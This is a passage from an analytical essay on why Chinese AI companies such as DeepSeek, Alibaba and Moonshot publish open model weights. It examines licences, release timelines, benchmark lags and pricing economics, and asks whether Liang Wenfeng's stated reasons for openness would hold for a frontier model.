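# Why Chinese AI leaders say they open-source their models, and whether those reasons would hold at the frontier

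## What open weights are, and when a stated reason becomes a commitment

Most of China's leading AI companies give away many of their language models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Baidu have each released models that anyone may download, run and alter for free. The leading US developers mostly sell access to their best models and keep the models themselves private. Chinese executives have explained their choice in interviews, earnings calls, investor meetings and stock exchange filings, nearly always while their companies trailed the Americans. People who rely on Chinese models therefore need to know whether these companies would keep publishing them if one reached the frontier, the level of the most capable models anywhere.

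### Weights, licences and hosts

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set in training and determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can train it further for a new use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer or a partner, and customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. API customers usually pay by the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

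The executives nearly always say "open source", but they use the term loosely. In software, it means publishing the code from which a programmer can rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the finished program. To rebuild a model from scratch, an outsider would also need the training data and the training code, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on Chinese open-weight models, that developers seldom share that much. Lim and Wen (2026) make the same distinction between open-weight and open-source models in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*. Moonshot AI uses the narrower term "open-weight" for its newest model in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Users who have the weights can keep and improve that model, but they still depend on the developer for its successor.

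A licence sets out what people may do with the weights. Many of the best-known Chinese releases use one of two permissive software licences. DeepSeek-R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 came with the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came with Apache 2.0. Both licences allow use, modification and redistribution, including for profit. Apache 2.0 also gives users permission to use any patented technology in the model, which the MIT licence does not. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence. The one added requirement, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, is that a business must credit the model if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

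A developer cannot in practice take back a model released under such terms. The Apache license makes its copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT license lacks those words, and lawyers could argue about the omission, but it has no end date or termination clause. If DeepSeek deleted R1 from its own pages, everyone with a copy could still use it and pass it on.

A developer can release its next model under different terms, or withhold the weights, and terms have become both looser and stricter. Alibaba limited two sizes of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024. In 2025 both companies chose the more permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences for more capable models. Tiezhen Wang, who until recently worked with Chinese labs at Hugging Face (the main website for publishing weights), says in Differentiated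 Understanding's podcast interview *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping* that Moonshot added conditions to its licence and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, then wrote a stricter one.

Wang traces this tightening to third-party hosts, companies that run another company's open-weight model and sell access to it. Hosts have a market because the largest open models are far too big for an ordinary computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so most people who want to use it will pay Moonshot or another company to run it. A host also has no training costs to recover. The developer of a closed model can keep its price multiple, the price it charges divided by its own cost of serving the model, high for as long as no rival model is as good, but the developer of an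 open model must also compete with hosts selling the same model.

### Five companies and two years of releases

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its work. It sells API access to its V-series and R-series models, but most of its money has come from its backers. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported on its second round of outside investment, in October 2026. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays that Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the most, and that state-owned investors supplied about 27%, up from 2% in the first round.

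Baidu is a listed company that built its business on search and advertising, and it makes the Ernie models. Alibaba, also listed, earns most of its money from online shopping. It is also China's leading seller of cloud computing, or rented computing power, and its cloud subsidiary builds the Qwen models. Moonshot AI is a private Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, among others. It sells access to its Kimi models through apps and an API. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University, raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies, and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It makes the GLM models and sells API access and installations for clients.

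The current run of releases began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The chip maker Nvidia then lost more market value in one day than any company in US stock market history. Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April. In June, Baidu, until then a prominent defender of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July.

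DeepSeek's V4-Pro dates from 24 April 2026, according to the discussion under *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 then reached first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, which is programming that a model does by itself over many steps. On 17 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at a state-backed AI conference in Shanghai.

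Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and published its weights on 12 August. It was the first model from the company's top "Max" tier that Alibaba had opened, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). On 16 November, Alibaba launched its new flagship (a company's most capable model at a given time), Qwen4-Max, only through its own services, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba plans to publish weights for smaller Qwen4 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days before the Qwen4-Max launch.

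That model also best shows how close Chinese companies have come. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now led overall with 368. On the day each model's weights were released, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

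Other measures give different results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second among all models at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?*, from earlier in the year, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, which developers have less chance to train for. Raschka points out that US companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. Three months behind the best public US model is therefore a fair working figure, but it probably understates the gap.

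(Strictly, these studies compare open models with closed ones, and Qwen4-Max is both Chinese and closed. But its published results are mixed, and on one test of computer use, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Stan gives it 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.)

### From reason to commitment

A stated reason is an explanation a leader has given for releasing weights. A commitment is a statement about future releases that binds the company in some way or would harm the company if broken. People confuse the two most easily when the speaker is sincere, so it helps to work through an invented case.

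The founder of a small start-up tells a magazine that the company publishes its weights because nobody has heard of it, and because good engineers want to work where their work is public. The founder is sincere. If the start-up were the only seller of its model, it could bring in 20 million yuan a year in revenue. It charges 6 yuan for a million tokens that cost it 2 yuan to serve, a price multiple of three. Other companies that host the model have the same costs but charge 3 yuan, which is still profitable, and they take half of the start-up's sales. Publishing costs the start-up 10 million yuan a year in revenue and saves it perhaps 30 million in advertising and recruiters' fees.

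Three years later the start-up has the best model in the world. As the only seller it could take 4 billion yuan a year, but if it published the weights, hosts would again take half. The 30 million has shrunk, since customers and engineers now come by themselves. The founder keeps the next model closed. The reason given to the magazine applied to an unknown company, so the founder neither lied nor broke a promise. Now suppose the founder had also signed a five-year contract to give a cloud provider the weights of every flagship model to publish, with a penalty of 3 billion yuan for each one withheld. Closing the model would then cost more than a year's gain from it, whatever the founder had come to think about openness.

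To find out which situation a real company is in, one can put five questions to whatever its leaders have said:

1. What reason did the leader give, and to whom?
2. On what condition does the reason depend?
3. Does that condition weaken or strengthen as the company nears the frontier?
4. Does anything bind the company, such as a charter, a contract, a listing document or a promise with a date?
5. Has the company kept to it when that was costly?

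The audience matters because different people want to hear different reasons, all of which may be true. Developers care about being free to adapt a model and run it where they like. Recruits care about credit. Wang says that researchers want their names on public work, and that companies struggled to hire the best of them without releasing something. Investors need to hear how a free model leads to income, and the usual answer, which Meinhardt and colleagues call indirect monetization, is that a large body of users will go on to buy other products. Officials have reason to welcome a release because President Xi Jinping has pledged support for open-source models. The setting also affects how far readers can rely on a statement. A company faces legal claims if it misleads investors in a listing document, but not if it makes a hopeful remark to a magazine. Even a listing document, though, usually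 describes a strategy that the company remains free to change.

Leaders often leave the conditions on their reasons for openness unstated, so one has to infer them. According to Wang, executives thought before DeepSeek's success that a mediocre model might as well be open but a good one was worth keeping closed. Afterwards they saw a high score for an open model as the best advertisement they could get. Moonshot had been spending tens of millions of yuan a year on ordinary advertising, and the users it brought in soon left. The new reasoning favours opening good models too, but it depends on the company's need for attention, which is smaller at the frontier. Not every reason weakens there, since researchers presumably want credit for the best model in the world at least as much as for the tenth best.

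Moonshot has made a binding promise specific enough to check. On 23 October 2026 it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API with the words "Full model weights will be released by Nov 4, 2026", which Willison quoted the same day. The weights appeared on 4 November. Moonshot gave something up by releasing them, because other hosts could then sell a model that stood near the top of the rankings. But it had picked the date itself, only twelve days ahead, and must have allowed for the loss. It would be much stronger evidence if a company made such a promise years in advance, then found itself in the lead and published anyway.

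A dated promise also applies only to the model it names. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, it said it would release the weights the next week (于, 2026, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*), and it did. Three months later it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which the promise had not covered.

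## DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, has made a far broader promise than Alibaba's. In July 2024 an interviewer reminded him that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had started out open and later closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he answered, "We will not change to closed source," and named no model or date.

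The interviewer worked for Waves (暗涌), a business publication owned by the news company 36Kr. Liang rarely talks to the press. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Sun (2025), a scholar of Chinese media in Sydney, counted only two interviews Liang had given about the company, both to Waves. He gave several reasons for openness in them, and those reasons don't all depend on the same things.

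### May 2023: a plan to share "most" results

The first interview appeared on 23 May 2023, less than a month after DeepSeek got its name and before it had released a model. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) asked how DeepSeek would make money. Liang said the current thinking was to "share most of our training results publicly", and that this was compatible with selling something. He wanted even the maker of a small app to be able to use large models cheaply, and he did not want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. He added that the big companies might tie their models to their own platforms, while DeepSeek's would be open.

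This was a plan, and Liang hedged it ("most", "what we are thinking now"). But his worry about monopoly, unlike most reasons for openness, gets stronger near the frontier. A company that has the best model and keeps it private is the monopolist he described. Cheap access would address much of the same worry, however. In 2024 Liang defended DeepSeek's low API prices in nearly the same terms, saying that everyone should be able to afford AI. DeepSeek could still say that if it closed its models and kept prices low, but customers would have to trust it not to raise them.

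Liang told Yu that "we probably can't" find a commercial reason for the research. Venture capitalists had been wary of funding it because they wanted products soon and a way to cash out, so High-Flyer would pay for it.

### July 2024: the question about the moat

By the second interview, DeepSeek had an advantage it could lose. In May 2024 it had released V2, whose API cost 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices too. V2 was cheap partly because of a new design called multi-head latent attention, which reduced the memory needed for the attention part of the model to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek had published the design along with the weights, so the interviewer asked what moat (an advantage rivals cannot easily copy) the company would have if anyone could take its inventions.

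Liang answered that keeping a disruptive technology secret protects a company only temporarily, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, whose members built up know-how as they worked and formed an organisation that could innovate. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing its models and papers. He said engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

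ChinaTalk translates the next sentence as saying that contributing "earns us respect", but Sun's "an additional honour" is closer to the Chinese, 额外的荣誉. Liang then said that a company that gives in this way also has cultural appeal.

### What a temporary lead is worth

Liang was right that others would catch up, but he said so as a follower, and followers have a motive to believe it. ChinaTalk's August 2026 assessment of Liang, *The DeepSeek Thesis*, similarly says of his long time horizons that it suits a follower to hope the race is far from over.

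For a leading company, the length of its lead matters less than how much it can earn during that time. Raschka estimates that closed US models now lead by about three months, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lead at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Meanwhile, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

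Some rough arithmetic shows the size of the temptation. Revenue of $65 billion a year is about $178 million a day, or $16.6 billion over a lead of 93 days. Suppose that hosts would take half the sales of a published model, as in the invented case of the start-up. Then staying closed is worth about $8 billion in revenue over three months, and over $32 billion if the lead lasts a year. The leader keeps that money after the lead has gone. (A Chinese leader might well have a shorter lead than this, because its American pursuers would have more chips. That helps Liang's argument somewhat.)

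A company that sells its best model while nobody else has one as good can also spend the proceeds on training a better one, so it may stay ahead for years even if each lead is temporary. The sums needed are large. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than its founders thought a non-profit could raise.

Liang half conceded this later in the same interview. Asked whether technology could set a company apart if there were no secrets, he replied that copying takes time and money. He gave the example of Nvidia, whose chips in theory contain no secrets, but whose rivals must assemble a team and then chase the next generation, so that the moat "remains quite wide". The same would seem to apply to the developer of the best language model. Liang probably differs from such a developer more in his aims than in his view of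 moats. He told Waves that DeepSeek's main goal was not selling cloud services but AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). The temporary-advantage argument supports publishing only for a company that can do without the income from being ahead.

His claim that publishing loses nothing has a similar condition. It was nearly true in July 2024, when Liang said that DeepSeek priced V2 only slightly above cost, because a third-party host with the same costs could hardly have undercut it. But DeepSeek's own analysis from February 2025, which ChinaTalk cites, put income from R1's API at $562,027 a day and the profit at 545% of cost. The price was therefore about 6.5 times cost, which left hosts plenty of room to undercut it. Chinese businesses and government bodies were also connecting R1 to their internal systems, and under the MIT licence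 DeepSeek earned nothing from the copies they ran themselves. DeepSeek now had some income to lose by publishing, though the sums were still small. Anthropic's daily revenue in August 2026 was some 300 times R1's daily API income.

### The team and the honour of giving

Liang's point about the team explains why DeepSeek could survive publishing its work, but it doesn't give a reason to publish, since a closed company also benefits from its team's know-how. The reason is in the second half of his answer, where he says that openness rewards the engineers and attracts more of them.

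That depends on what engineers want and what rivals offer. Liang said that many of his staff cared far more about research than about money, although Sun notes that he also pays extremely well. In 2024 the leading US developers kept their best work private, so a lab that published stood out. It stands out less now that researchers in China can also get public credit for their work at Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which publish as well.

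There is also a gap between the reward Liang described and open weights. He was talking about the satisfaction of having other engineers take up one's idea, and they could take up multi-head latent attention from the paper, without downloading V2. A company could go on publishing papers, keep its weights private and still offer its researchers much of this. (For a leader the paper may be the more expensive gift, since it helps rivals build their next model.)

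When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could remain the first choice for talented people while seeking so little publicity, Liang said that the hardest problems attract the best people most, and that DeepSeek was working on them. He didn't mention openness. A lab at the frontier would attract them for the same reason whether or not it published.

In 2016 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, then one of its backers, that as the company got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI left out the end of that sentence when it published the email in 2024. VentureBeat quotes the missing part, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Like Liang, he valued openness because it helped with recruiting, but he expected that reason to hold only for a limited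 time.

OpenAI is only one company, but it resembles DeepSeek closely enough to take the comparison seriously. The Waves interviewer noted the resemblance in 2024, and so did Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. Schneider saw both as very small labs led by young chief executives who were driven by curiosity and a very long view. He recalled that in 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had essentially no idea how the company would make money.

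The evidence on whether DeepSeek's culture keeps people from leaving is mixed. Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, personally scouted Luo Fuli, one of DeepSeek's young researchers, according to KrASIA. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, an unsigned summary and so a weak source, lists several core members who left between late 2025 and early 2026, among them a core author of R1 and a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, whom Tencent hired. According to the same summary, more people chose to stay. Publishing may hurt retention as well as help it, because rivals can use a paper's author list to decide whom to approach.

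### Contributing instead of freeriding

Liang spoke with most feeling about China. He said that through thirty years of computing, Chinese companies had made money by building applications on other people's inventions. They had treated Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, as something that fell from the sky every 18 months, when generations of engineers in Western technical communities had produced it. As its economy grew, he said, "China should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding". He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was one of imitation versus originality, rather than the one or two years people often cite.

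He also argued on practical grounds that somebody in China had to work at the frontier. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice again because they used data less efficiently. He thought Chinese chip makers struggled partly because they had no technical community around them and got their information second-hand.

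This reason doesn't weaken as a company improves, since the best model is also the largest contribution. But it is mainly a reason for doing original research, which need not be open. Nvidia, Liang's example of what a technical community can achieve, sells its chips and does not give away the designs. Liang also regarded OpenAI as a pioneer even though it kept GPT-4 closed. The reason supports open weights only if other people in China learn more from a model they can download. That is plausible for chip makers, because they can test and tune their hardware on the model itself. But DeepSeek could give the weights only to a few Chinese chip makers, under contract. And if the aim is to strengthen China, officials might one day conclude that the country gains more by keeping its best model at home.

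### "First" a strong ecosystem

Liang's one stated reason for promising not to go closed-source was that it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. He did not say what would come after that. The Chinese text in 暗涌 also says "first" (先), and he may have meant only that an ecosystem matters more than early profits. Read literally, though, his reason allows DeepSeek to reconsider once the ecosystem exists.

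Liang described an ecosystem in which DeepSeek would make the underlying models and do the advanced research, while other companies would build products for businesses and consumers on top. Open weights help with this, because a company will more readily build on a model that nobody can take away or make more expensive. If DeepSeek later closed its models, it would also anger the companies that had built on them. But plenty of businesses build on closed models through an API, as Anthropic's revenue shows, and a developer with the best model would have less need to reassure them. Liang also kept the option of making applications himself "if needed", which would put DeepSeek in competition with the companies building on its models.

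Liang risked little by saying this in 2024. DeepSeek had no outside investors to complain that he was giving away an asset, and he said it had no plans to raise money in the short term. He said the US ban on selling advanced chips to China was the problem, and that money never had been. He also signed nothing that would stop him from changing his mind. In its introduction to the translation, ChinaTalk credits DeepSeek with having "committed to open sourcing all of its models", but Liang never said "all". DeepSeek could therefore publish most of its models, hold back its flagship, and still argue that it had not gone closed.

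So far DeepSeek has not tried that argument. It released the weights even for V3, which had a restrictive licence, and according to ChinaTalk it released every model from R1 to August 2026 under the MIT licence. This record is some evidence that DeepSeek will keep its promise, especially since R1 brought it customers all over the world and it could have closed its next model to keep more of their business. But R1 trailed the best closed models, and DeepSeek has not yet had to decide what to do with a model that leads the world. It has also lost some of the independence that made the promise easy to keep. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) reported that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in 2026 in its first round of outside funding, including 20 billion of Liang's own money. The rest came from investors such as Tencent, who may one day question why the company gives away its best product.

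## DeepSeek: what Liang told investors in May 2026

On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke online for about four hours to some of the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, before their money arrived. He kept returning to why the company gives its models away. In the Waves interviews he had mostly talked about culture, talent and what China owes to other people's inventions. This time he also told the investors how much profit DeepSeek wanted from its API, and how much it would have to seek before publishing the weights hurt the company.

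### A machine transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed

The public knows about the meeting from a leaked Chinese transcript that began to circulate in July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Software produced the transcript from a recording, so it is full of misheard words and unfinished sentences. At one point Liang seems to discuss catching up with models called "Office" and "MIS" or "MILES". The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy that translated part of the session, says MILES is DeepSeek's own training software. But Liang and his questioner are talking about a large foreign model that its developer had not released, so the names seem more likely to be mishearings of Anthropic's Opus and Mythos. In one English version, Liang decides "not to open source", the opposite of what he argues throughout the Chinese text.

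The transcript is probably genuine, even though Bloomberg had not verified it. Bloomberg's Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July, partly because reports of Liang's comments to investors had frustrated him. Bloomberg had separately reported that Liang promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open models. Liang also predicts in the transcript that successors to V4 will understand images natively, and V4.1-Flash did so in September, well after the transcript came out. The transcript's numbers are less reliable than its argument, because a misheard figure is much harder to spot than a misheard sentence.

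### Restraint as a strategy

Liang began with the company's vision, which he described as great goodwill towards the world and a wish to do something useful for it. This vision "itself requires open source", he said, and without it he could not organise his staff. He contrasted DeepSeek with another company, whose name is redacted in the transcript. That company also published its models, but Liang thought it did so under pressure and against its wishes.

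He then made a commercial argument, which he admitted sounded odd. An ordinary software market might be worth a few billion dollars a year, which is small enough for one company to hold, and giving the product away may destroy most of its value. AI might come to account for a tenth of humanity's GDP, and Liang thought nobody could keep a market that large for themselves. A company that wants 5% of world GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, until somebody asks for too little to survive. A company that wants to succeed must therefore limit what it takes. Publishing the weights and charging low prices were two ways to do that.

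Liang called this restraint "a strategy" and said it made DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. When R1 brought in many new users in early 2025, DeepSeek did not try to make money from them or build the next great Chinese app. He called those opportunities sesame seeds, small gains compared with the watermelons further on. He also said that a company that grabs less makes fewer enemies. He was willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work, since he had published it anyway and lost nothing if they succeeded.

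Liang also meant this restraint to hold the team together. He said the one interest DeepSeek could never give up was keeping its people from leaving. He was sure that if they all stayed, they would build AGI sooner or later. He said DeepSeek had priced one model high because it feared too much demand, and when it cut the price to a quarter, employees cheered in the company's group chat. At most companies, he said, nobody would cheer a price cut that halved revenue.

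Liang's argument from GDP gets stronger near the frontier, if anything, because governments and rivals will resist a leader more than a follower. But, as with his worry about monopoly in 2023, a closed company could address it by charging little. The argument also assumes that customers can easily switch to whoever charges less. kuber.studio, a personal blog that went through the whole transcript, objects that this is true only of commodities, and that Apple has kept high margins for two decades because using an iPhone is also a habit. Liang's account leaves some room for this objection, because he expected competing models to end up differing in cost, user experience and how early they arrive. A company that is months ahead can sell something that a lower-priced rival can't yet offer.

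Liang told the same investors that the funding round had removed much of the risk of losing staff, because they now held valuable share options. He thought the mission still mattered, especially to those with fewer share options. But DeepSeek now has another way to keep its researchers, so it depends less on openness than it did in 2024.

### The strongest model, "probably"

In 2024 Liang had said flatly that DeepSeek would not go closed, but he was more careful with the investors. He told them "I think we will open-source" and "our strongest model will probably also be open-source". The Chinese word translated here as "probably" is 可能, which can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably". Reuters, relaying a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, used "likely". The kuber.studio post overstates his position by listing "going closed-source, ever" among the things to which he said no.

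Liang's hedge matters because it concerns the strongest model, which his 2024 promise did not mention. The word 可能 ("possibly") is only weak evidence of doubt, though, since he uses it constantly, including about things he plainly believes. His reason was also weaker than a principle. He saw no benefit in staying closed, or at least no certain one, and gave the example of ByteDance, whose closed models had, as far as he could see, brought it no advantage. But ByteDance competes in China with open models of similar quality. A company with a model that nobody else could match might easily see a benefit in keeping it closed.

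Liang made a firmer promise when he addressed whether the published model was the same as the one DeepSeek ran for its own customers. "It is the same," he said, adding that DeepSeek would not publish a worse model and keep a better one for its own service. Outsiders can check this, at least roughly, and so far the evidence mostly supports him. DeepSeek (2026) released the weights and API for V4.1-Flash together on 10 September 2026, and said the model beat its larger and older V4-Pro.

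A report in November seemed to contradict the promise. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) described a developer who ran 50 private test tasks and found that the hosted V4-Pro passed 32 of them, up from 24 for the August version. The article concluded that DeepSeek had quietly switched customers to an unreleased V4.1-Pro. But DeepSeek had announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready, so the developer may simply have measured V4.1-Flash, whose weights were public. Trying out V4.1-Pro on customers for a few weeks before publishing it would strain the promise without really breaking it, though keeping the model on DeepSeek's own servers for good would break it.

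### Ten months and a multiple of six

Most companies that publish their weights are vague about how they can afford to, but Liang gave a specific pricing rule. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that servers bought at the market price pay for themselves in ten months. He thought this was a reasonable profit given the risk and the earlier investment, but when someone at the meeting said it was too much, he agreed that prices could come down.

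The rule implies a price multiple. Suppose the servers cost 100 million yuan. To repay that in ten months, they have to bring in 10 million yuan a month. Over five years of use, they would bring in 600 million yuan, or six times what DeepSeek paid, which is the multiple Liang used. Over three years, they would bring in 360 million yuan, and the multiple would be 3.6.

Both figures leave out running costs such as electricity, buildings and staff. If those came to 50 million yuan over the five years, the total cost would be 150 million and the multiple would drop from six to four. Both also assume that old machines keep earning as much as new ones. Liang expected the multiple to fall to three or four in time. But six is close to the 6.5 that DeepSeek's figures for R1 implied in February 2025, so the rule seems to describe what the company had been doing.

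Liang told the investors to write off Nvidia's chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most, because Huawei's chips are already two years behind and will soon use too much electricity to be worth running. If DeepSeek moves its service to Huawei chips and keeps to ten months, its multiple will fall from about 6 to about 3.6.

Suppose DeepSeek charges *m* yuan for every yuan it spends on serving tokens (its price multiple), and a third-party host spends *k* yuan to serve the same tokens. The host can charge less than DeepSeek and still make a profit only if *k* is smaller than *m*.

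Liang was certain that no host could undercut a price of six times DeepSeek's costs, and so open source "does not affect my income". He conceded that openness would get in the way of profit for a company that wanted to charge 100 times its costs, because a host with costs twenty times DeepSeek's could still charge far less than that.

In his example, the company would have to cut its price from 100 to just under 20 to keep its customers, giving up four-fifths of its revenue from the same tokens. It might have to go lower still, because hosts would have a strong incentive to reduce their own costs with so much revenue to win. DeepSeek therefore loses little revenue by being open only because Liang has already decided not to charge as much as he could. He said that demand hardly changed with price in DeepSeek's range, so doubling the price would nearly double his revenue, and that he chose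 not to do it. A company with the best model in the world would need far more restraint, since its customers would have no alternative.

### Can hosts really not match DeepSeek's costs?

Liang thought hosts could not compete, mostly for organisational reasons. DeepSeek publishes how its models work, but running them cheaply takes a lot of engineering. In his view, small companies lack the people for it and big ones struggle to get departments to cooperate, while DeepSeek is the right size. He put Alibaba's and Tencent's costs at several times DeepSeek's.

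"Several times" could mean six or less. If Alibaba's costs were four times DeepSeek's, it could charge less than six times DeepSeek's costs and still make a profit. Hosts outside China have a further advantage because they can buy Nvidia's newest chips freely. DeepSeek struggles to buy them, and Liang estimates that it needs four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to do the work of one Nvidia GB300.

Hosts also have very low prices to beat. Outside busy hours, DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash, $0.15 per million new input tokens, and $0.003 per million input tokens that it has already processed and cached (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). All three prices double at busy times. A host that profitably sold the same model at the same quality for less would refute Liang's premise.

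The cache shows best how *k* could be high. A model that works as an agent rereads the same files and instructions again and again, and a server that has stored its earlier calculations does not have to repeat them. On 1 December DeepSeek published figures for two hours of its own service. The average request had about 98,000 tokens of input, and 97.2% of the input came from the cache, according to 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). DeepSeek therefore had to process only about 2,750 tokens afresh for each request. A host without a cache would have to process all 98,000, or 36 times as many. Even a host that found 90% of its input in a cache would process 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek. (Writing the answer costs much the same either way, so the ratio for the whole service is lower.)

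A host's size also matters, because a cache helps most when there are many customers and plenty of storage. In its announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek offered to help anyone planning to run the model on 2,000 processors with a storage cluster attached. Few hosts are likely to give one model that much hardware. Liang's premise looks plausible for small hosts, but much less so for a large cloud company that seriously pursued the business.

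DeepSeek's own figures also cast doubt on whether its multiple is still modest. 每经网's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) reported that DeepSeek earned 118 yuan per Huawei card per hour at off-peak prices. A card that earned this around the clock would take in about 860,000 yuan in ten months. If DeepSeek really needed ten months to repay its hardware, each card and its share of the equipment would have to cost that much. The 16,000 cards that Huawei had promised DeepSeek would then cost nearly 14 billion yuan, over a quarter of the funding round, but Liang had told investors that this was not a large order, so the cards presumably cost much less. Either they are idle for a good part of the day, which is fairly likely, or DeepSeek is earning its money back faster than Liang said it wanted to, in which case its multiple is higher and hosts have more room.

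DeepSeek also published software that is more useful to its competitors than those figures. In October it released DeepInfer, the software behind its own service, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December it added the code it uses in production to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the code is under the Apache 2.0 licence and covers memory management, communication between chips and task scheduling.

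Releasing this code is better evidence of Liang's sincerity than releasing another set of weights would have been. He had told the investors that he did not fear competition from hosts, but worried that they would run the model badly or at too high a cost. His case for openness assumed that hosts' costs were far above DeepSeek's, and the code helped hosts close that gap. If he had secretly relied on the gap, he would have kept the code private. However, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher quoted by 科技日报, said that DeepSeek had not yet published everything a complete service needs. He said the parts not fully public included the distributed cache and the software that balances work between copies of the model. Lacking the full cache would hurt a host most.

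DeepSeek also stood to gain from open-sourcing its inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, reports that DeepSeek said it wanted to help more teams use Chinese chips. Liang had predicted in May that within a year people would stop thinking of Chinese chips as hard to use, and that only production capacity would hold them back. He wants that to happen because he can't get enough chips from anyone. Publishing the code serves this aim whether or not DeepSeek's models are at the frontier, but it would do so equally well if DeepSeek kept the next model's weights private, since the code is separate from the weights.

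### New shareholders and a possible listing

DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June. Sinocism's (2026) translation of Guiji Guancha Pro's account lists the main contributions. Liang's was the largest, followed by Tencent's 10 billion yuan and CATL's 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the venture firm IDG Capital invested 3 billion each, and a national AI investment fund invested 1 billion. The round valued the company at about 367.5 billion yuan ($54 billion) before the new money.

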